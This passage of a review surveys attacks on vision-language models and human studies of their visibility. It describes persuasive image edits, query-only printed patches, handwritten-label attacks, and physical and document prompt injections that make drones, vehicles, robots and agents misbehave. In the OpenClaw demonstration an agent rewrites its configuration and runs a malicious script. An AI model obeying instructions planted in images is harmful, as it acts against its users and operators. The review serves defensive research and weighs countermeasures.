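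Even this search may be unnecessary. The researchers used a program to summarise what the successful edits had in common, such as evening light for houses and furnished rooms as backgrounds for products. They wrote these themes into a single editing instruction and applied it to 20 new images per task. The results were significantly better than those of the general edit on every task except products, probably because different products, such as backpacks and beds, need different edits.

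The human results come from 154 people in three experiments. In the first, 64 participants made 30 choices each, and the edits influenced them about as much as they influenced GPT-5.2. Selection rates rose most for optimised portraits of job candidates, from 18.6% to 72.1% with CVPO, while those for products rose from 38.0% to 60.4%. Optimising with CVPO beyond the first edit did not produce a statistically significant further gain in people.

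In the second experiment, people and models chose differently. When the optimised images of the three methods competed, GPT-4o chose CVPO's images 75% of the time and VTG's 18%. The 50 human participants chose CVPO's 52% of the time and VTG's 51%. An experiment of that size could miss a small preference, but it is very unlikely to miss one as strong as GPT-4o's. The longer search seems to have found details that affect models' choices but not people's.

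### Evening out the images before the choice

Cherep and colleagues also tried a defence they call image normalisation. Before the model chooses between two pictures, an image editor makes them more alike in features that should not affect the choice, such as lighting and background. The editor can repeat this several times to undo edits that accumulated over many rounds.

The models' choices were closer to even after three passes than after one, but they still chose the optimised images more often. The models also changed their answers more often when the order of the images was reversed, as expected if the images had become harder to tell apart.

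The third human experiment, with 40 participants, gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Averaged over the four tasks, people chose the optimised image about 74% of the time without normalisation and 55% after three passes. This corresponds to a fall in the choice model's utility gap from about 1.1 to 0.2. The advantage disappeared for products.

Normalisation can harm honest sellers because it changes their pictures too. In the experiments, it moved the original images towards the optimised ones and the optimised ones towards the originals. An agent that used it would compare edited pictures instead of the ones the sellers supplied, and the editor could remove a real difference by mistake. The agent would also have to edit images before every comparison, which would be expensive for a shopping agent that looks at hundreds of listings.

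### Where presentation ends and attack begins

Cherep and colleagues say that their edits are not adversarial perturbations, because people can see them and they typically aren't meant to deceive. But they also warn that a seller could use the same procedure to gain an advantage without improving the product.

Many of the edits, however, changed more than presentation. Houses gained pools, patios and outdoor kitchens and lost their power lines. Hotels gained marble tables and new staff. To check that the subjects were still the same, the researchers asked people to match originals with their optimised versions in sets of ten. Both raters got only 11 of the 400 pairs wrong, and ten of those were portraits. But people can recognise a house even if someone has added a pool. A model that prefers the edited house has correctly identified what the picture shows, but the listing is false because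 the real house has no pool. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance is fuzzy and that such amenities may be a rational reason to choose an image. Their figures therefore probably overstate the effect of light, framing and background alone.

Suppose that every detail stays true and the seller only photographs the house at dusk. An adversarial example has to make the model err, and it is hard to say what the error would be here, because neither choice is wrong if the model has two pictures and no other information. Estate agents use this light because people respond to it too, and a definition of "attack" that included it would also include most advertising.

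If the user has said how to choose, a choice based on the photo can be a mistake. For example, an agent told to buy the cheaper of two identical kettles would be wrong to pick the more expensive one because its photo is better lit. The experiments do not show how often this would happen, because the models received images and a task but no competing facts such as prices.

An edit can also count as an attack if it appeals to the agent but not to the person it acts for. CVPO's images are a mild example, since models strongly preferred them to VTG's and people did not. A seller who optimised images for such preferences could win sales that the buyer would not have approved, even with an accurate photo. A useful test is whether the image leads the agent to a choice that its user, knowing the same facts, would reject. This works better than judging the seller's intent, because an honest photographer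 might produce the same image by chance and the buyer would be no better off. By this test, some edits that look like ordinary marketing are natural-image attacks, but a flattering photo that would also have persuaded the user is not.

### A printed patch designed by queries alone

The edits in *Visual Persuasion* shift a choice between two options. *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, AAAI 2026) aims for a much stricter result, a printed patch that looks natural in its surroundings and makes a model give one exact answer. Its method designs the patch without gradients from the victim or a surrogate VLM.

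The patch starts as a picture of something real, such as a dog, and the attack adds noise of up to 16/255, so it is a pixel perturbation inside a natural-looking image. Two constraints are meant to make the patch blend in. One favours patches whose pixel values are statistically related to those of the neighbouring areas. The other keeps the patch's mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of the area it covers and of the whole image. During the design, the attack also varies the lighting, rotates the patch by up to 30 degrees and bends it slightly, so that it still works when photographed from a different position.

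To improve the noise, the attack tries many small random changes and sends each result to the model. A text encoder measures how similar the model's answer is to the target text. A change scores +1 if the similarity is above 0.55 and −1 if it is below. The attack multiplies each change by its score, averages the results, and moves the noise in that direction. The process may use 10,000 queries.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on four open models: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. With "I don't know" as the target, the models gave exactly that answer in 84.5% to 90.1% of attempts. When the researchers printed the patches, pasted them into real scenes and took 100 photographs, the success rate for two different target texts was 69.9% to 75.7%. Starting from a picture of a cat or dog instead of noise lowered the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

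These rates are surprisingly high. A patch of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values. If the attack spread its queries over 100 steps, it would test 100 random changes per step, and by the earlier formula the estimated gradient would have a similarity of about 0.05 with the true one. That formula assumes exact scores, but the attack gets only a plus or minus sign for each change, which carries less information. At the start the signs may carry none, because if no answer resembles the target, every change counts as −1 and the average direction is random. The paper does not explain how the attack gets past this stage. It is also unclear how such faint noise survives printing and photographing, which can easily alter colours by more than 16/255. Other researchers need to reproduce the result, preferably on a closed model, before it can count as evidence that queries alone can force an exact answer.

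Even if the result holds, few attackers could make 10,000 queries. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, at most 24% of respondents described a system that would let an outsider make that many. A bystander near a robot usually cannot send images to its model, and would have to design the patch on another copy of the same model. Liu and colleagues call their printed patches imperceptible against the background, but they did not test this on people.

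## Experiments with readable text in images and physical scenes

Written words are among the easiest natural-looking things for an attacker to add to a scene. A pen and a sticky note can be enough, and some of these attacks need neither gradients nor queries. How well they work depends on whether the text is only a label or an instruction to the model, and on how exact a result the attacker needs.

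### Why a label can override the object

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found that CLIP classifies an object with a handwritten label on it as whatever the label says. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a clock" and choosing the most similar one. As Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) explain in *Not What You Asked For*, writing in the picture activates text-like features in the encoder, which compete with the visual evidence. A clock beside the word "taxi" gets the wrong label if

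cos( f(image), g("a photo of a taxi") ) > cos( f(image), g("a photo of a clock") )

where f is the image encoder and g is the matching text encoder.

CLIP's training probably encourages it to read text in images. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) reports that about half of the images in LAION-2B, a web dataset that developers use to train such encoders, contain text. When a caption repeats the words on a book cover or shop front, reading those words is an easy way to match the image to its caption.

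*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, in places including homes, shops and streets. To isolate the word's effect on accuracy, the researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the colour of the note. They then had 99 CLIP-type encoders choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

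The handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. For the OpenAI encoder inside the LLaVA models, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the writing drew this encoder towards the wrong answer rather than just confusing it. Digitally added words had a stronger effect, lowering accuracy by 36 points on average, so digital tests may somewhat overstate handwriting's effect on encoders.

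Training data also affected the results. An encoder trained on an unfiltered web collection identified the right object in 88.7% of the photographs, compared with 71.2% for the same design trained on pictures selected with OpenAI's CLIP. A CLIP model gives high scores to pictures whose visible text matches the caption, so an encoder trained on pictures selected by those scores probably learns to rely on visible text too.

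Complete VLMs did better than their encoders, and some did much better.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA's encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |

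The two LLaVA models use the same encoder, yet the one with the larger language model made far fewer mistakes. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, and the larger language model is better at distinguishing the object from the writing beside it. Other factors matter too, since Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. The test offered only two answers, one of which was the written word, whereas a model answering an open question might mention both the clock and the note.

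### Labels and instructions

A word such as "taxi" gives the model false evidence about what is in the picture, so it can mislead even a plain classifier that has never learned to follow instructions. In a visual prompt injection, by contrast, the model may recognise everything in the scene correctly, including the text, and then follow the text as an instruction.

Better reading should therefore have opposite effects on the two attacks, because it helps a model see that a note is only a note but also makes written instructions easier to follow. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted the injected text best, and suggests that this is because it reads text in images less well. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, similarly attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better text recognition. Both explanations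 were proposed after the fact, but they give reason not to assume that more capable models are automatically safer.

Some signs both misdescribe the scene and direct a drone to a location, such as one that falsely marks a crowded roof as a safe landing site.

### Text planned to fit the scene

Early experiments usually placed the words in the middle of the picture or on a blank margin. *SCENETAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method meant to make the text look like part of the scene. A language model uses the picture and the user's question to choose a plausible wrong answer and a surface that could carry writing. A diffusion model then draws the text into the picture. The attacker needs the image, the question and the correct answer, but no access to the target model's internals.

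The reported success rates count every wrong answer, including those a model would give without an attack. GPT-4o's average rate over six sets of questions was 15.8% without added text, 23.4% with text in the middle of the picture and 33.8% with SceneTAP. SceneTAP therefore added about 18 percentage points. Its effect varied greatly with the task. When GPT-4o had to name an object and choose between two answers, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 7.8%, but on questions about driving scenes it rose from 47.1% to 73.4%. Three open models were more vulnerable, and their average rate rose from 26.0% to 56.6%.

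ChatGPT rated how natural the text looked on a scale from 0 to 10. SceneTAP averaged 4.7 to 6.1 across the different sets of pictures, while text in the middle of the picture scored at most 3.3. These scores have limited value because they come from a model, and ChatGPT had also planned the text. Even if the scores are accurate, SceneTAP's pictures look only moderately natural.

Cao and colleagues also printed the text for four scenes, attached it in the planned positions and photographed the result. Several models gave the wrong answer again. This shows that the effect can persist when the text is printed, but four scenes are too few to estimate how often it does.

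### Signs in front of a vehicle

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* reports a larger trial. The attacker knows little more than the system's name and uses that name in the injected text. The researchers first tested ten models from 2024 in a simulated city and simulated rooms, where the models answered questions about the scene, planned tasks and chose directions. The attack's success rates ranged from 16% to 98%, and most were above 70%.

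An attempt counted as a success if the target word appeared anywhere in the answer. This criterion is lenient, especially for navigation, because a correct answer can also contain a word such as "stop". Unlike SceneTAP's results, these rates have no baseline for the same scenes without the text.

The team then put printed text in front of a small ground vehicle whose camera sent pictures to six of the models. Each range below runs from the least to the most vulnerable model.

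| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 61–100% |
| Dusk | 62–98% |
| Night, 9 pm | 55–97% |
| 1 metre away | 81–99% |
| 3 metres | 50–89% |
| 4 metres | 36–71% |
| 5 metres | 5–36% |
| Seen from straight ahead | 67–99% |
| Seen from 45° to the side | 53–82% |
| Seen from 60° to the side | 3–31% |
| Strong blur from rough ground | 25–55% |

Distance and angle affected the attack's success rate, but darkness made little difference. The paper calls the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, which is true up to about 45° but not at 60°. The models probably had trouble reading the squeezed letters at 60°, because smaller size cannot fully explain the drop. A flat sign seen from 60° looks about half as wide but keeps its height. Doubling the distance halves both, yet the success rate at 2 metres was still 67% to 98%. Volunteers still rated the readability of the text at 60° as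 3 out of 5.

The distance limits protect a moving vehicle less than a fixed camera. A vehicle driving towards a sign may act on text at 2 metres that it could not read at 5 metres.

The paper also tests two kinds of defence, each in a strict and a loose version. The first is an instruction to ignore either all text in the surroundings or only text that is irrelevant or potentially harmful. The second uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in images, to cover either all writing or only writing with certain keywords. All four versions reduced the attack's success. Covering all writing worked best, but it also hides the signs that a navigation assistant needs. The loose versions keep those signs but miss more attacks, because injected text need not contain any of the keywords.

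### Drones, driving and tracking

The attacker in *CHAI* also knows the system's task and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and can query the same model beforehand. Both assumptions are plausible when a robot runs on a commercial model that anyone can use, although not every operator's prompt leaks. The attack uses the model's answers to search for a sign that works on several pictures of a scene, varying features such as its wording and colours. Appearance affects the result, as a sign that failed in one set of colours worked in another.

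Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, a drone must choose a roof for an emergency landing, and the attacker wants it to choose the crowded one. In the second, a car waits at a crossing, and the attacker wants it to drive on while pedestrians are in front of it. In the third, a drone looks for a police car, and the attacker wants it to follow another vehicle. An attempt succeeded only if the model gave the output the attacker had chosen. The table includes how often the model gave that output with no sign present, and the last column shows results for pictures that the search had not used.

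| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL2.5 | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL2.5 | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

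On GPT-4o, the signs cause almost all of the effect, which also appears on new pictures. The attack affects InternVL2.5's driving decisions much less than the results first suggest, because the model chose the dangerous action in 33.1% of cases on the new pictures without any sign. The attack added only about 18 percentage points. SceneTAP was designed to mislead models that answer questions, not to control drones, which helps explain its low score for landing.

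The researchers also printed the signs and put them in front of a small robotic vehicle. The success rate exceeded 87% under varying lighting and viewing conditions. The experiments did not include real drones or full-size cars.

### Household robots and smart glasses

A mislabelled object can cause errors long after the label has left the camera's view. Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that has to find an object and move it somewhere else. The attacker is a visitor who leaves a sticker naming a common household object and doesn't need to know the robot's software or exact task. When the robot mistook another item for the one it was looking for, it stored the wrong name in its three-dimensional map of the home. It later relied on that map and sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong item.

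The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), with viewing angles that the attacker did not control. The robot often fails without any attack, so the researchers used only the 59 of 1,199 available trials in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker. With so few trials, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. More importantly, the robot's original object detector does not respond to writing, so the researchers added CLIP to represent systems that rely on CLIP. The result shows how an error spreads through such a robot, but not how common the weakness is in homes.

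Two defences for CLIP reduce mislabelling caused by readable text but don't eliminate it. One adds a learned marker to the names that CLIP compares with the picture. The other switches off the few parts of the image encoder that pass on information about writing.

Smart glasses expose a person directly to the model's mistakes. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a blind user who asks whether the way ahead is safe and receives a wrong answer because of text near stairs. Other scenarios include false directions, a refusal to help and insulting descriptions of people. The attacker can place text in the scene but cannot touch the glasses or see the question, so they have to guess the question from the location, which is easy near stairs or an exit.

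The researchers took photographs with smart glasses in more than 200 places and tested 12 models. They report success rates of up to 96% in simulation and 60% in real settings. Typical rates were lower, but the gap suggests that simulated results overstate what attackers can achieve with real cameras. The team proposes two defences. One reads the text in a picture, scores how suspicious it is and covers the riskiest parts. The other detects unusual changes that text causes inside the image encoder and weakens them. Both reduced the attacks' success on the team's own pictures, and the models remained useful for their original tasks.

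### When the attacker needs an exact command

Most of the physical trials required a single word or a choice among a few actions. An agent that can send messages or delete files calls a tool, which means that it outputs a function name and its arguments in a fixed format. One wrong character can make the call fail. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues set four conditions for a practical attack:

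1. The user asks a genuine question about the image, which the attack has to compete with.
2. The attacker changes only the image.
3. The attack must produce a specific harmful result.
4. It must work without access to the model's internals.

Two tests used 100 document images paired with ordinary questions about them. In the first, the attack succeeded only if the model made exactly the tool call the attacker wanted, although the model's instructions allowed such calls only when the user's request required them. In the second, the model had to reveal a fictional person's private detail, which its system prompt told it to keep secret. The table gives the results for tool calls.

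| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE: noise computed on CLIP encoders | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TransferEns: noise computed on three open VLMs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTTA: noise computed to imitate a written instruction | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| LangVPI: readable instruction | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Repeat-After-Me: readable text revised after each failure | 47% | 47% | 85% |

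For private details, Repeat-After-Me succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts on these three models, while none of the other attacks exceeded 1%. The researchers set no limit on the noise used by ARE and TransferEns, so a tight perturbation budget does not explain why those attacks failed. Such noise can make a closed model describe a different picture, but it rarely produced an exact command here.

The comparison still favours the adaptive text, because Repeat-After-Me could query the victim model up to 1,600 times per image, while the noise attacks never queried it. Before any revision, Repeat-After-Me's text produced the intended tool call in only 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readable text therefore still beats noise when neither can query the model, but by only a few points on the two strongest models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where most of its success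 comes from the queries.

An attacker who cannot query the target model can try text developed on another model. Text that the researchers optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they kept the same model but moved successful text to a different document with a different question, the rates were 30% and 56%. This test is closer to the situation of an attacker who posts an image without knowing what the user will ask.

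The physical trials reported higher success rates with far less access, but their success criteria were easier and their commercial models were from 2024. The results cannot separate the effect of stricter goals from that of better-protected models.

### A demonstration on a real agent

Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, software that lets a VLM act on its owner's computer. In their set-up, the agent answers messages in a public channel on the chat service Discord, and an untrusted member of that channel tries to make it overwrite one of its configuration files. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt every time it starts, so a false permission there can remain in force until someone notices it.

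OpenClaw warns the model not to follow instructions in outside messages. In a simulated version of the agent, malicious text messages alone succeeded in 32% of attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5. A text message together with an image succeeded in 100% of attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% on GPT-5.5. The team then sent one image and one text message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed the file, and after a further message it downloaded and ran a malicious script.

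This is strong evidence that such attacks can cause real damage, but the experiment does not meet the researchers' own condition that the attacker changes only the image. The message helped, and the experiment did not test the image without it. An attacker who can only put a picture on a web page would not have that help.

### Defences against written instructions

The researchers tried seven simple defences on the images from the tool-call test.

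| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Tell the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Tell it to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Compress the image as a JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrink the image and enlarge it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add an OCR transcript without suspicious text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
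| Add that transcript and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add a full transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. The instruction about tools protected Claude and Gemini fairly well but did almost nothing for GPT-5.5. Shrinking and enlarging the image had the opposite pattern, perhaps because GPT-5.5 needs sharper text. Providing the full transcript, with a notice before and after it that the contents are untrusted, protected the three models most evenly. It worked better than removing the suspicious text from the transcript, possibly because the model still receives the original image and can read the removed text there.

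These figures are likely to be optimistic, because the team developed the text against undefended models. An attacker who knows about a defence could revise the text until it works again, which the experiment did not test. However, the image always arrived as part of the user's message, whereas many agents receive images as the output of a tool. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well in that case, because developers train models to give such output less authority than the user's words.

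### Does readable text look natural?

Readable text is visible to anyone, but an image containing it can still look ordinary if the text appears where people expect writing and its content makes sense there.

Labels can meet both conditions easily. A brand name on a shoe or the word "organic" on a jar looks ordinary even if it is false. SCAM's sticky notes are a weaker case, because the word "taxi" on a note beside a clock is odd, though few people would suspect an attack. Street signs also look ordinary from a distance, but their wording may raise suspicion up close, since a poster with instructions for a named robot on what to answer makes little sense to a pedestrian.

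Instructions on documents fit the description "natural-looking" least well. The images in *Repeat-After-Me* look like normal pages with one extra line, but that line is unrelated to the document. Anyone who reads a receipt with a command on it can see that something is wrong. The attack depends on nobody reading the page closely, which is a reasonable assumption when an agent processes hundreds of files.

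Making the line less noticeable weakens the attack on some models. Very small text reduced the success rate for tool calls from 47% to 7% on Claude Opus 4.7 and to 5% on GPT-5.5. When the text almost matched the colour of the page, the rate on both models fell to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed tiny or faint text in more than three quarters of cases, so making the text hard to see did little to weaken the attack on that model.

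*Devil in the Lens* includes two other ways to hide the meaning from people: writing in a language the wearer cannot read, and fluorescent text that is hard to notice. Foreign writing on a wall looks natural, even though its content would alarm someone who understood it. Text that appears only after a service resizes the image is different because nobody can read it in the original.

A platform that checks images cannot simply reject those containing writing, because many ordinary pictures contain some. Wang and colleagues point out that it can look for the same words on many different pictures, so they studied attackers who use each word only once. Choosing words that CLIP rated as similar to each picture raised the success rate by 21% over a random choice. A filter is less likely to flag a set of images without repeated words, but the words were bright yellow and still looked unnatural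 to a person viewing any single image.

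## Studies of whether people notice

Researchers who say that people will not notice their attack images often rely on automatic scores or on a few pictures printed in the paper. Some have shown the images to volunteers, who picked out from under a fifth to nearly all of the altered images, depending on the study. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers ran the test.

### Three ways to run the test

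In a side-by-side comparison, a participant sees the original and altered images together and says whether they differ. This is the hardest test for an attacker to pass because any visible change counts, even one that would look normal by itself, such as a warm colour filter.

Participants who see a single image on its own can compare it only with their idea of what pictures normally look like. They may not notice a colour filter, since many ordinary photographs have one, but speckle on a clear sky may still look wrong to them. The wording of the question also matters, because participants can answer "Is this image altered?" and "Is this image realistic?" differently for the same picture.

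In a forced choice, participants must pick a fixed number of images, such as the more realistic of two or the 20 most altered of 40, so they cannot flag only the images they are sure about. This design is good for ranking attacks by visibility, but researchers can learn little from it about whether anyone would have reported a problem without being asked.

The chance level, the score someone would get by guessing, is 50% when participants choose between two images. When they judge images one at a time, there is no fixed chance level, because they can flag as many or as few as they like. Someone who flags 30% of images at random will "detect" about 30% of the altered ones. Researchers therefore also need the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that participants wrongly flag.

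Suppose Anna and Ben each look at 50 altered images and 50 clean ones. Anna flags 40 of each. Ben flags 20 altered images and one clean one. Anna's detection rate is 80% and Ben's is 40%, but Anna flags clean images as often as altered ones, so her answers don't distinguish between them. Ben is right about 20 of the 21 images he flags.

Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity:

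d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Anna's d′ is 0 and Ben's is about 1.8. If people's impressions of clean and altered images follow normal curves of equal width, someone with Ben's d′ would pick the altered image out of a pair about 90% of the time. Ben's detection rate is low more because he is reluctant to call an image altered than because he has trouble telling the images apart.

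### The test of M-Attack-V2

Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 images in random order, 25 with M-Attack-V2's noise and 25 without, and asked them to label each one. They tested two perturbation budgets and averaged the results over ten groups of participants. The table shows those results alongside the attack's success rates on three models from 2024 and 2025.

| | 16/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
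| Altered images that participants flagged | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean images that participants flagged | 2% | 6.9% |
| Attack success on GPT-4o | 99% | 93% |
| Attack success on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 77% |
| Attack success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 22% |

The researchers stress that 58% of the altered images at 16/255 got past people who knew they were looking for noise, but these participants were reluctant to call an image altered. They hardly ever flagged a clean one, and their d′ of about 1.85 implies that they would have picked the altered image out of a pair roughly nine times out of ten. At 8/255, d′ falls to about 0.9, which implies they would have picked correctly 73% of the time. Participants missed more altered images at this level and also wrongly flagged more clean ones, so the noise really was harder to see.

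Halving the perturbation budget reduces the attack's success only slightly on GPT-4o but eliminates most of it on Claude 3.7. The visibility an attack needs therefore depends on the target model.

Participants also had an advantage over anyone who checks images for a living, because half the pictures in the study were altered. If a platform received 100,000 uploads, including 100 attacks at 16/255, a moderator who performed like the participants would flag 42 of the attacks and about 2,000 clean images. About one in 50 flagged images would be an attack.

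In a second test, ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four noise attacks at 16/255. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half the images were altered and asked them to pick those 20.

| Attack | Share of its images that participants picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack | 30% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |

Because everyone had to pick 20 images out of 40, these four rates would average 50% whatever the images looked like. M-Attack's 30% means that AnyAttack and SSA-CWA looked worse, not that people would miss the other 70% of its images. If the researchers had replaced AnyAttack with something subtler, M-Attack's rate would have risen with the same images. The test does support the narrower conclusion that M-Attack-V2 is about as visible as M-Attack, even though V2's noise changes the pixels slightly more on average.

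### A larger study of attacks on image classifiers

The most thorough study is older and concerns image classifiers. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested 20 published attacks on six sets of images. Ten were evasion attacks, which mislead a finished model, and ten were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its training so that it reacts to a chosen trigger. Computer-science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with more than 30,000 judgements.

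| What participants saw | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original and the altered image side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| One image at a time, after three clean examples | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| One image at a time, without examples | 67.9% | 23.7% |

In the side-by-side test, the last column gives the share of identical pairs that participants said were different.

The detection rate rose when participants had no examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that this refutes the common claim that attack images easily escape novices who do not know the dataset. But false alarms also nearly doubled. The d′ for single images fell from about 1.5 with examples to about 1.2 without them, so participants became more suspicious and slightly worse at telling the images apart. These figures are rough because they average over very different attacks, but they are evidence against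 the paper's conclusion.

Participants detected evasion attacks that use noise, most of them at 8/255, at an average rate of 62% when images were shown side by side and 49.4% when single images were shown with examples. They detected attacks that paste a small patch into the picture much more often, at 92.7% and 89% respectively. The median time for 20 single images with examples was 66 seconds, or about three seconds each.

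The results depended heavily on the picture. Noise was harder to spot in detailed photographs and easy to spot on a plain background such as a wall or a blue sky. Five of the six image sets contained tiny pictures that the researchers had to enlarge, and some of these looked suspicious even before noise was added. Without examples, participants wrongly flagged 48.8% of the clean images in a set of digits on coloured backgrounds. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and most resemble what people send to a VLM, they wrongly flagged less than 5.5% of the clean images in all three tests.

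### Is the noise in current attacks visible?

Researchers disagree about whether people notice the perturbations, and few have tested it. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, object that black-box attacks typically need large perturbations. Their attack works at 2/255 and 4/255, but it has grey-box access to the victim's image encoder. To mislead models that use a different kind of encoder, they raised the budget to 16/255, which is also M-Attack's usual setting. They describe budgets of around 8/255 as within an imperceptible range, but they did not run a user study. Liu and colleagues, who asked people, conclude that a budget of 8/255 appears too strong to go unnoticed.

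The 27.4% that Zhao's team measured at 8/255 lies between these views. It is well below the 49.4% for noise in *Hide and Seek*, probably in large part because Zhao's team used ordinary photographs and Liu's used mostly tiny ones. At 16/255, "imperceptible" is the wrong word, because people who know what to look for find many of the altered images and rarely flag a clean one. At 8/255, whether people notice depends on the photograph. Neither team tested 4/255, where people would presumably notice least but the attacks also fail most often on closed models.

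As the ratings collected by Fezza and colleagues suggested, ε is a poor guide to visibility. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they control visibility through the budget rather than a measure of what people perceive. In *Hide and Seek*, PSNR predicted fairly well which noise attacks participants would flag in single images, with correlations of 0.80 with examples and 0.75 without (a higher PSNR meant fewer flags). The correlation for the L∞ norm was about 0.05, but this understates how well the norm predicts flagging, because most of the attacks shared one budget and the norm therefore varied little.

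Measures of distance from the original image, such as PSNR, are less useful for other kinds of change. Across all the attacks, PSNR's correlation with detection was 0.82 when people saw the images side by side, but 0.59 and 0.48 when they saw single images. These measures cannot show whether a picture looks normal to someone who has never seen the original.

### Are natural-looking changes harder to notice?

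The best evidence that natural-looking attacks can go unnoticed comes from one attack in *Hide and Seek*, which applies an Instagram filter to the whole photograph. Participants noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the original and filtered images side by side, but only 33% to 39% of the time when they saw the filtered image alone. People noticed an attack that slightly warps the image even less often. Participants flagged 17.8% of the warped images after seeing clean examples, not far above the 12.5% of clean images they flagged by mistake.

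However, both are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker trained the classifier to react to the filter or the warp. The results therefore concern only how the images look, and are not evidence that a filter would mislead a VLM nobody has tampered with.

Very fine noise was also hard to see. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses a model's gradients to search for the smallest change that causes an error. Participants noticed this change in only 23.3% of side-by-side comparisons, compared with 28.5% for the warp, and noticed it even less often with single images and examples. The attack needs white-box access, and such small changes are unlikely to transfer well to a closed model.

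Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, took a different approach and disguised large changes as something that belongs in the scene. In one example, a stop sign acquires what look like stains and discoloration, and a classifier no longer recognises it. Their method, AdvCam, minimises

L = style + content + smoothness + λ · adversarial

The style term measures how far the altered area is from the texture and colour of a reference picture, such as one of rust. The content term keeps the object recognisable, and the smoothness term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The adversarial term pushes the classifier towards an error, and λ sets its weight. Raising λ makes the attack stronger but the disguise worse, so the researchers increased it in steps until the attack succeeded.

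People judged AdvCam's images realistic 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for PGD noise and 19% for plain adversarial patches. The disguise therefore gains only 3.4 points over noise but 61.7 over a plain patch, which matters for a bystander who has to print something that a camera can pick up. How well AdvCam and PGD hide their changes also depends on how often people call untouched photographs realistic. If that rate is 82%, both attacks look almost as realistic as untouched photographs, but if it is 98%, both look clearly less realistic.

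In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2020), Bhattad, Chong and colleagues recoloured or retextured photographs to fool classifiers. They showed 598 online workers pairs of images, one original and one altered, and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered image nearly half the time, close to chance.

A result near 50% can result from either an excellent disguise or careless participants. Liu and colleagues first tried to run their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%. Across 200 questionnaires, those workers reported a difference in about half of the identical pairs and about half of the pairs that showed entirely different pictures. Liu and colleagues then recruited students instead. This objection applies less to the AdvCam figures, because people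 answering at random would not have rejected four out of five plain patches.

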